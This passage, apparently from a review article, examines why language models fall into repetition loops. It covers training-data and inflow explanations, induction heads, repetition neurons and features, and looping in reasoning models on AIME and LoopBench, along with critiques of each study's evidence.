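| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 28.35% |
| Merge only those that repeat | 8.1% | 27.12% |
| Merge a random selection of them | 8.1% | 37.56% |
| Favour new words over all earlier words | 100% | 4.44% |
| Favour them only over repeated words | 19.0% | 6.94% |
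| Favour them over a random selection of earlier words | 19.0% | 10.94% |

The claim holds up well for inflow. Merging only the pairs that repeat worked as well as merging all of them, and merging random pairs made matters worse. (Even the full method removed only a small part of the repetition here.)

The evidence is less convincing for the likelihood objective. Favouring new words over randomly chosen earlier ones still achieved 84% of the reduction in repetition that came from targeting repeated words. Any version of this remedy discourages the model from reusing words, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of repetition in the data from the effect of how the model learns from it.

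Li and colleagues also treated self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text, but *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) treats it as a cause that training should target directly. Models trained with repetition dropout still repeated some phrases but didn't get trapped in endless loops, as Li and colleagues would expect. But this doesn't establish that repetitive text causes self-reinforcement, since a method that stops a model from relying on earlier copies would weaken self-reinforcement whatever produced it.

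With repetition dropout, the model also still has to predict the repeated words in the data, but it has less opportunity to learn to copy them from earlier in the text. The result therefore fits just as well with the view that loops come from copying circuits in the trained network. These circuits are useful only if the training text contains repetition, but the same text might lead one network to copy much more readily than another.

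The evidence from newer models is less direct. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies in which 5.5% of word pairs repeat. The share of repeated pairs in the model's greedy output fell from 48% to 15%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, with 10.3% repeated pairs, raised it to 54%. The data explanation predicts this pattern, but Alpaca may also teach the model to answer briefly, which would itself lower the repetition rate because longer outputs repeat more.

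### The same training text in different models

If the training data determines how repetitive a model is, different models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. Seven of them form two groups of similar size trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The measurement starts with two random tokens. The model picks the most probable next token, and the procedure discards the oldest one, so the model's input is always two tokens. This continues until the sequence settles or the procedure classes it as cycling or wandering. Vera Zúñiga ran the procedure from 96 starting pairs for each model and calculated the share of runs that ended with one token repeating.

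| Model | Parameters | Runs ending on a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 45.8% |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1.0% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

Attention alone does not explain the difference. RWKV and Mamba carry a running memory forward instead of using attention, but GPT-Neo behaves like them even though it is an attention-based transformer like Pythia. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo also holds across model sizes. The share was at least 36% in four Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and at most 5.2% in three GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion.

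The newline token was the most common endpoint in all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models. The largest GPT-Neo reached it in 59% of runs, more often than three of the four Pythia models, but almost never kept repeating it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the runs tend to reach, while something else about the model determines whether that token repeats.

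The census also tested the inflow theory. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint had a higher inflow than at least 90% of tokens, as Fu and colleagues would predict. But common words tend to have high inflow because they are common. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, only one model's endpoint stood out for its inflow. This supports Li and colleagues' view that inflow isn't the underlying cause.

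The census has serious limits as evidence against the data explanation, most of which Vera Zúñiga states. It compares finished models without changing their training, so it can't overturn an experiment that did change it. The models in each group share the same text and approximate size, but they differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order. The tokenizer could matter a great deal for newlines, since it determines whether several blank lines become one token or a series of identical ones.

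A comparison of two Pythia models with 410 million parameters doesn't settle the matter either. The model trained on the full Pile scored 45.8%, and the one trained on a version with near-duplicate documents removed scored 42.7%. But the cleaned version was smaller, so its model read the text about one and a half times to reach the same amount of training, which put back some of the repetition that the cleaning had removed.

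The measurement also differs from ordinary text generation. It uses a context of only two tokens, involves no sampling, and has no established relationship to the repetition rate of ordinary output. In a companion study, adding nine tokens of text in front changed how a model was classified. Vera Zúñiga is an independent researcher working alone. Among the models trained on the Pile, only the Pythia family settles on a self-repeating token, so the contrast may reflect something peculiar to Pythia. The census gives a reason to doubt that training text alone determines how a model repeats itself, but testing this would require training different networks on identical tokens and measuring the loops in what they write.

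## How one repeat makes the next more likely

The first repeat in a loop can have a different cause from the repeats that follow. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) quote a passage in which Pythia-2.8B describes changes to a recipe. The narrator adds a little more salt, then pepper, garlic powder, onion powder and oregano, mostly in sentences of the same form. The next ingredient is basil, and every sentence after that adds basil again. Running short of likely ingredients may explain the first exact repeat, but not why the model never went back to salt or ended the text.

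Greedy decoding, repetitive training text and unfamiliar contexts may all help produce a first repeat. Each repeat in the context then makes the phrase more probable, and this self-reinforcement sustains the loop.

If a model has a constant chance $q$ of leaving the loop in each cycle, the loop lasts $1/q$ cycles on average. If $q$ is 10%, the average is 10 cycles, and about a third of loops last that long. If the repeats have reduced $q$ to 0.1% by then, those loops last another 1,000 cycles on average. Preventing half of all first repeats would halve the number of loops but would not shorten the rest.

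The change is hard to see in the probabilities of single tokens. For a 25-token sentence, a 10% chance of leaving per cycle corresponds to an average probability of about 99.6% for each token, and a 0.1% chance to about 99.996%. Greedy decoding needs much less than this. It stays in the loop as long as each token of the phrase is the top choice, even if some of them have a probability of only 40%. (Whether the chance of leaving can fall fast enough for a sampled loop to last forever is a separate mathematical question.)

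### Measuring the effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues made the founding measurement in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a 750-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia articles, each test text repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. The texts were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. The model wrote none of this text, so neither the decoding rule nor the model's own mistakes could affect the result.

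Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token in the $n$-th repeat, with $n = 0$ for its first appearance, and let $L$ be the number of tokens in the sentence. The first two of their three quantities are

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} p_{n,l}, \qquad \mathrm{IP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\,\#\{\,l : p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}\,\}$$

TP is the average token probability. IP is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were the first time. The winner rate (WR) is the share of tokens that are both more probable than they were the first time and the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick.

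Suppose the tokens in a four-token sentence start with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 5% and 30%, and in the next copy these become 40%, 60%, 15% and 25%. The average probability (TP) rises from about 16% to 35%. Three of the four tokens became more likely, so IP is 75%. If only the first two tokens are now the model's top choices, WR is 50%.

With one earlier occurrence in the context, IP was above 90% for book sentences, Wikipedia sentences and random strings. All three quantities rose with further repeats, then levelled off. The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Book and Wikipedia sentences levelled off at a high value after a few repeats, while random strings climbed more slowly. This makes greedy decoding prone to loops, because it produces likely sentences, which reinforce themselves fastest.

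IP counts any increase, however small, so the 90% figure doesn't show how large the increases were. Some of the first increase may also have causes other than copying. A sentence about a crater makes later words about craters more likely, even in a different sentence, and a string of random tokens may make more random tokens likely. But neither effect explains why probabilities keep rising as identical copies accumulate.

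### How an induction head copies

In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds up their information in proportion to the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that makes B more likely to come next after a sequence of the form A B … A. In the simplest models that have one, it works with another head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models don't have induction heads.

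*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a cat. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat. The cat":

1. The head in the earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The match is at "sat", so this position gets a large weight.
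3. The head copies the token it finds there by raising the score of "sat" as the next token.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to the full stop, then to "The" at the start of the next copy, and so on. The network doesn't need to store the whole sentence or count the copies, because each copied token is the cue for the next.

More copies give the head more matches. As a toy example, suppose a matching position gets 20 times the weight of any other, and a ten-token sentence follows 100 tokens of unrelated text. After $n$ copies there are $n$ matching positions and $100 + 9n$ others, so the matches receive this share of the head's attention:

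$$\frac{20n}{100 + 29n}$$

The share of attention is 16% after one copy, 37% after four and 59% after 20, and it approaches 69% as copies accumulate. Attention is not the same as output probability, and a real model has many heads, but this calculation reproduces the rise and the ceiling that Xu and colleagues measured. Duan and colleagues also found that reasoning models' attention concentrates on recent repeats.

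*When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that total attention to a block of repeated words grew with the number of copies in three of four models. But at a position away from the block, additional copies made the repeated word first more likely, then less likely. In ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in blanks, the word's average probability was 0.1% without the block, 29.4% with the block cut to three copies, and 26.0% with 30 copies. Extra copies may therefore make a sequence more likely to continue without making its words ever more likely elsewhere.

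When users ask a model to repeat a single word, it often drifts into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) links this failure to attention sinks, the disproportionate attention that models give to the first token of a text.

Induction heads also connect the copying explanation to the one based on training data. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. If so, repetitive training text helps form the circuits that later copy text in the output.

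### Switching off neurons, features and heads

An induction head could sustain a loop by copying. To test whether particular parts of a network do sustain loops, researchers switch those parts off or amplify them.

Hiraoka and Inui studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the loop with its average in the first 30 tokens of the loop. The few neurons with the largest increases, which they call repetition neurons, became more active as the loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

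They then generated 100 new looping texts per model and set these neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons reduced it by less. In one case, Gemma-2B had been listing parts of a house and got stuck repeating "The driveway?". With 600 of its 294,912 neurons switched off, it left the list and started a normal paragraph about homes. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose moderately for the three English models and much more for the Japanese one, although that test was in English.

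Amplifying the repetition neurons made more texts loop. In a typical case, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, as one would expect if these neurons promote copying. But amplifying random neurons also caused many loops, and with 500 repetition neurons amplified, Gemma-2B's perplexity exceeded 100. Some of these loops may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from a particular copying mechanism.

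Hiraoka and Inui conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem. That figure seems too precise, because if a network has several parts that can sustain a loop, switching off one of them will understate how much it normally contributes.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations amplifies it:

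$$\hat{x} = x + \lambda d$$

where $x$ is the original activations, $d$ is the direction and $\lambda$ is the strength. Yao and colleagues amplified features one at a time and kept those that made the output repetitive. They then changed all of these features in a layer at once. The table gives their repetition score, which is based on repeated single words, for questions that ask for lists:

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features amplified | Random features amplified | Repetition features off |
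|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The large scores under amplification are expected, because the features were selected for them. The last column is better evidence, and its effects range from halving the score to barely changing it. On ordinary factual questions, which caused less repetition, switching the same features off changed the score by at most 0.02.

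The features that appeared in more than one set of questions concerned names, times and mathematics. Amplifying a feature for names might fill the answer with names, which would raise a score based on single words without involving any general tendency to copy.

Yao and colleagues report little harm to the models, but their perplexity results are mixed. On the list questions, perplexity rose from 8.70 with greedy decoding to 23.14 for GPT-2, and fell from 16.72 to 10.39 for Llama. Loops are very predictable, so higher perplexity in the output can simply mean fewer loops, and we can't tell from these figures whether the models lost other abilities.

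Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that induction heads dominate the output scores during a loop, outweighing the other attention heads. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, but the theory still appears in other work, such as the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026).

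Several heads may contribute to copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines small models at a stage of training when they do worse than chance at choosing the right name in a sentence. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time and looked for heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely and improved its lead over the alternatives, including a repeated name. Between 4% and 17% of heads passed this first screening. In two separately trained models with 160 million parameters each, 21 and 12 of the 144 heads passed.

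### The same loop from different mechanisms

Many loops continue despite these interventions, as one would expect if loops don't all work the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this by getting Pythia-1.4B to produce the same loops in two ways. They first cut off 16,000 human-written sentences after 50 characters and had the model continue them with greedy decoding, which led to repetition in 82% of cases. They then gave the model two copies of each repeated phrase without the original opening, which always produced the loop again.

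In the natural loops, the model gave the repeated phrase a high probability from the first cycle. In the prompted loops, the probability started much lower and rose sharply once the context contained two copies. The researchers also estimated whether each attention head favoured the loop's next token or the most likely alternative. In the natural loops, many heads favoured the loop's token and none strongly favoured the alternative. In the prompted loops, a few heads provided most of the support for the loop's token, while several others favoured the alternative.

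The loops also responded differently to nucleus sampling. After several copies, the prompted loops usually kept the same phrase even when the software sampled from a wide range of tokens. The natural loops changed more, though the model often went on to repeat something else.

This is suggestive, but Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch any heads off, so their results don't show which heads the loops depend on. They also selected the natural openings because the model looped on them, which may explain some of its early confidence. The difference also faded as the loops went on. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, but in the natural loops they peaked only after a couple of cycles, when there were enough copies to match. The loops may plausibly start in different ways and then come to rely partly on the same copying mechanism.

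Repetition can have quite different causes in other kinds of model. *Context Tokens are Anchors* studies diffusion models that handle both images and text and, unlike the models above, don't have to write one token after another. Repetition often appears in these models when engineers speed them up by caching, which means reusing earlier calculations.

### Copying is also useful

Removing the copying mechanism altogether would be a poor fix, because a model needs to repeat names and terms where they belong and to learn from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads play a major role in this learning.

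Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured the trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to label a new string after showing it ten labelled examples, such as "XKXK" with the label Foo and "WUFZ" with the label Bar. Other tasks used different letter patterns or pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Pattern recall is the share of patterned examples that the model labels correctly. In a separate test, they switched off the same kinds of components at the start of loops in 100 texts.

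| Part switched off | Loss of pattern recall (percentage points) | Effect on looping texts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 1.5 to 7 | Fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 | Up to 40% fewer loops |
| The 3% of heads that match repeats most strongly | 53 to 77 | Sharp drop in loops |

Switching off the induction heads and the late neurons together reduced pattern recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the neurons, which promote copying. The drop is consistent with this, but also with the heads and neurons working in parallel. Targeting the heads is also imprecise, since removing more than 3% of them brought some repetition back, and removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

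Switching off the heads did less damage than the drop in recall suggests. In the task with strings like "XKXK", recall fell by 77 points for patterned strings but rose by 14.5 points for the others. The two groups were the same size, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. Part of the effect was that the model answered "Bar", the label for unpatterned strings, more often.

The objection still applies to the late neurons and the heads, but much less to the middle neurons. Switching off the middle neurons lowered translation quality by less than one point of BLEU, a standard 100-point score, while switching off the late ones lowered it by between 3.6 and 12 points. The copying that sustains loops therefore seems at least partly separable from the copying the model needs for tasks such as translation.

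But even a model that predicted human text perfectly would show some self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues found that 0.02% of sentences in Wikipedia articles repeat the previous one. Suppose this is the chance of a repeat in ordinary text, but one text in 10,000 is something like a log file, where each line has a 95% chance of repeating the last. Before any repeat, the chance that the next line copies the current one is 0.03%. After one repeat, it is about 31%, because the text may well be a log file. After two, it reaches 95% and stays there.

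A reader who finds the same line three times in a document is right to expect a fourth. But in a loop, the model wrote those lines itself, so they aren't evidence of what the user wants. Ordinary next-token training on human text doesn't teach the model to treat its own repeats differently from those in a human document. Xu and colleagues' training method, DITTO, penalizes repeated sentences directly and reduced loops without worsening perplexity on human text.

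## Why reasoning models get stuck on a problem

Chat models had largely stopped looping by the time reasoning models appeared, but the problem returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that the chat versions of Phi-4 and one of the Qwen models barely looped, while the reasoning models in the same families looped heavily. Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues once the text repeats, but not why a model working on a mathematics problem keeps coming back to the same point in the first place.

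### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They collected 20 responses for each combination of model, problem and temperature, and applied their 30-token test to every response.

Several of the models were distilled, meaning that their developers trained them on reasoning written by a larger model, the teacher. With greedy decoding, the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker-3 looped in 30% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 10% at 7 billion, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

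A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop exactly as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues name errors in learning as a key cause of looping. This is true almost by definition, because any difference between student and teacher counts as an error in learning, and it leaves open which errors produce loops. The student's size can't be the whole explanation, since the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen is as large as QwQ-32B but looped about nine times as often.

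Harder problems caused more loops. For each model, the researchers ranked the problems in each contest by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then pooled the five hardest and the five easiest from every contest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often got stuck while presenting a finished answer, and they reached that point more often on the easy problems.

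One of those Phi-4 models had some extra reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate. The extra training made little difference here (45% against 43%), but one pair of models isn't enough to show whether reinforcement learning matters in general.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates the problem with probability $p$. There are $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct step. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives restating a probability of $q_0$ and the correct steps $q_1$ to $q_n$, training minimises

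$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

A sum of this form is smallest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each of the five steps forward has a probability of 14%, and restating the problem has a probability of 30%. The teacher usually moves forward, but the student restates the problem under greedy decoding. Restating leads back to the same choice, so the student restates it again.

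Greedy decoding gets stuck when $n$, the number of indistinguishable steps, is greater than $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the teacher restates. This takes three steps if the teacher restates 30% of the time, and 20 if it restates 5% of the time. This may be why reasoning models loop more than chat models, whose training examples contain much less restating and backtracking.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle in which they could define progress exactly. The puzzle is a network in which a start node connects to a central root node, and five separate four-step paths lead away from the root. One path ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections in scrambled order. In the training examples, a walker moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

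Only the step at the root is hard, because the model has to work out which path leads to the goal before it writes the first step. Everywhere else there is one way forward. The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters from scratch on two million of these walks. With greedy decoding, it often alternated between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths to two steps, the model learned which path to take, and the loops disappeared.

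The derivation assumes the student's next step doesn't depend on its earlier ones. But the transformer still looped when it had its whole walk in context, including every earlier return to the start.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, a software error left padding (filler that makes training examples the same length) unmasked during training. The researchers retrained the affected models, which changed some results but not the main conclusions. The error did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

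A model that is too small can also fail to learn the right step. On two-step paths with a larger set of node labels, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A 2-layer model returned about 10 times per test on average, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. But the small models also gave returning more than its 30% share. Counting each walk equally, the 2-layer model gave it about 36% and the 1-layer model about 53%. In the derivation, the easy step keeps exactly its share, so the small models must have made some further error. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple, common actions first and overuse them.

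The evidence from real reasoning is weaker. In the problem about pairing twelve letters, the researchers cut off OpenThinker-3's response just before its final loop and let the student and the teacher each continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 found a needed insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's. The student therefore rarely finds the right step, as the theory requires, but it may not have learned the step at all, rather than confusing it with several others.

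### When the same mistake comes back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the walker in the training examples chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the path was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a 20% probability. The trained model's probabilities were off by around five percentage points.

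Greedy decoding turns these small errors into loops because the errors persist from one visit to the next. The model's top choice at the root was the same on consecutive visits 80% of the time. If the errors had varied randomly, the model would soon have tried every path. With greedy decoding, it took its most-visited path about 12 times per test and reached the goal in 44% of tests. Adding even a little randomness to the choice raised the success rate to about 99%.

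Pipis and colleagues argue that a model gets stuck for reasons beyond copying its last choice. The second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding doesn't pick that path. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the model may have taken that path on a visit before the last one.

The loops disappeared when the training examples favoured untried paths. The researchers lowered the probability of each visited path by 10 percentage points and divided those points among the other paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path had a 10% probability and each of the other four had 22.5%, a gap too large for small errors to reverse. The retrained model never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

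A hard step and a persistent mistake can also combine. Suppose there are ten paths. The teacher takes the right one half the time and divides the other half equally among four wrong ones, giving each 12.5%. At first the student can't tell any of the ten apart. Once it has tried a wrong path and come back, it can recognize that path from its own history. It has learned that the teacher repeats such a path 12.5% of the time, and it splits the remaining 87.5% equally among the other nine, giving each about 9.7%. Greedy decoding therefore repeats the only path the model could have ruled out. A model trained on this version took its most-visited path 17 times on average and succeeded in 15% of tests.

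On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker-3 kept leaving the last digit out of a sum. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five greedy continuations. OpenThinker-3 repeated the mistake two or three more times before noticing it. In 50 sampled continuations at temperature 0.7, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake every time and OpenThinker-3 corrected it 19 times.

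Later in the same response, OpenThinker-3 got stuck listing the same sums of three digits. When QwQ-32B continued the response from that point, all its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. A model that rarely loops in its own reasoning can therefore loop when it continues text that another model has already made repetitive.

### How a few looping examples make loops permanent

In the puzzle where the walker could jump back to the start, the probability of going back stayed near 30% or fell, no matter how long the loop had lasted. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only alternated between the start and the root. After this change, the probability of going back usually rose towards 100% as a loop continued. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34, and the success rate fell from 20% to 10%.

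A perfect predictor would behave much the same way, as in the log file example, because each return makes it more likely that the walk is a looping one. Its probability of going back again would be 60% after four returns and 99% after seven.

The experiment suggests that self-reinforcement in language models could come from very few highly repetitive documents. It doesn't rule out other causes. Training only on these walks does little to teach a model the general copying that a language model learns from ordinary text.

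### What LoopBench measures

Unlike AIME, Duan and colleagues' LoopBench is designed to cause loops. It has 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types involve arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places, using long division, square roots or Newton's method (a way of improving an approximate root step by step). The other four are Tower of Hanoi, route planning, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and the prompt includes an instruction for the model not to skip any steps.

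The benchmark counts two kinds of verbatim loop. A numerical loop repeats digits, and a statement loop repeats one or more sentences. The table shows the results for some of the models. The open models ran at temperature 0.6, and the closed models, which are 2025 versions, ran at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
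| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-base (no chat training) | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking on | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in every kind of model, while statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. The closed models did better than most open ones, and somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests. Four closed models other than Gemini and Claude ran with thinking on and off, and only four of those eight combinations exceeded 15% for numerical loops. According to the summary, most of these models exceeded 15%.

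Some of the problems are flawed, which makes the rates harder to interpret. One printed example asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which exceeds the benchmark's 500-digit limit. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one token per digit, the benchmark counts those zeros as a numerical loop.

One route-planning example has no solution. The task is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), where each move changes one coordinate by 1. Apart from the two endpoints, the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0, changes by 1 with each move and has to reach 36, so every path passes through a forbidden point where the sum is 3.

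Two of the printed responses show how such problems can cause loops. In one, Qwen3-32B worked on a puzzle about twelve people who each make a statement about the others, and found two correct assignments of truth-tellers and liars. But it reasoned that such a puzzle usually has only one solution, concluded that it "must have made a mistake", and checked again with the same result until it was repeating whole paragraphs. In the other, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B worked on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks and a fixed number of moves for each disk. This version is impossible because the rules allow two of the disks only one move each, and every disk except the largest has to move at least twice. The model tentatively concluded that the puzzle was impossible, but didn't accept this and continued.

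Duan and colleagues attribute statement loops to impasses, in which a model can't find a solution and doesn't stop. In these two cases, though, the model had already found the answer, or strongly suspected it, and got stuck because the answer didn't match what the question seemed to ask for. Nobody has reported how many of the 700 problems have this defect, so we can't say how much it contributes to the statement-loop rate.

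### Before and during a loop

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones to find out what triggers verbatim repetition. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before the repetition began, and they also received more of the model's attention. These words were already typical of the semantic loops that come before verbatim repetition. The researchers conclude that this attention drives the loop, but the comparison can't establish that, because a model that keeps failing will write "Wait" more often, whatever causes the failure.

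Once verbatim repetition begins, the model's entropy collapses. Entropy measures how widely the next-token probabilities are spread:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability. In the two models studied closely, it fell abruptly to near zero at the start of a loop. The activations for the same word in successive copies of the repeated text also became almost identical.

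A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a model's state from its activations. In these two models, linear probes distinguished looping text from normal text with at least 99% accuracy. That isn't very surprising, because the input already contains the repeated text, and a program that counted repeated strings could distinguish them without the activations. Predicting a loop before the text repeats is a harder test.

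### Predicting a loop

The early-warning method of Duan and colleagues gives each sentence a score $x_i$ from the linear probe, with higher scores for sentences that resemble those in a loop. It then keeps a running total:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

where $r$ is the average score in normal runs. Suppose $r$ is 0.2. A single sentence with a score of 1.0 raises the total to 0.8, and two sentences at −0.5 bring it back to zero. Six sentences in a row at 0.7 raise it to 3.0. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several consecutive sentences, between three and five depending on the model.

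When the method predicted a loop correctly, it did so on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition. Without the requirement that the total stay high, the method caught slightly more loops but gave false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal runs, instead of 24% to 34%.

Even the lower range is surprisingly high. The researchers set the threshold above the highest total in a calibration set of normal runs, so other normal runs should rarely exceed it unless they differ from the calibration runs in some important way.

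The test also used equal numbers of looping and normal runs, which makes the method's alarms look more reliable than they would be where loops are less common. For Qwen3-8B, the method detected 64% of loops and gave false alarms in 30% of normal runs. If 100 out of 1,000 runs looped, which is close to the model's statement-loop rate on LoopBench, the method would raise 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so a developer who stopped every run with an alarm would mostly be stopping normal runs.

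Duan and colleagues suggest inserting a sentence that tells the model to conclude. When they inserted it after the text had already repeated, 58% to 82% of looping runs ended their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. Inserting it at the early alarm raised this to between 66% and 88%, a gain of one to four runs out of 50 for each model. They didn't report whether the answers were correct.

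### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and size, and conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause. Their figures agree more closely than these conclusions suggest:

| Model | AIME, greedy (Pipis) | LoopBench, statement loops | LoopBench, numerical loops |
|---|---|---|---|
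| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | not tested | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | not tested | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | not tested | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

In both model families tested on LoopBench, larger models get stuck in statement loops less often. But larger Qwen3 models get stuck in numerical loops more often, at all three temperatures Duan and colleagues tried. The two trends nearly cancel, so the three Qwen3 models have similar total loop rates of 29%, 27% and 31%. Larger models may be more likely to carry out a long calculation in full, which gives them more opportunity to get stuck in one.

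Differences between families also hide the effect of size. Across the 12 open reasoning models tested on LoopBench, the correlation between size and statement loops is only about −0.19. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped far more than much smaller models from other families, but both studies found that QwQ-32B, which is the same size, rarely repeats sentences. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than its size.

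The decoding settings also differed. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding with no repetition penalty. Duan and colleagues sampled from the open models at temperature 0.1 or higher, with a mild penalty on words already used. In their test on the 2025 AIME problems, with one response per problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 5 of 30 (17%) at temperature 0.1, compared with the 49% that Pipis and colleagues measured over two years of the contest. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions each looped on three problems. These counts are too small to show an effect of model size.

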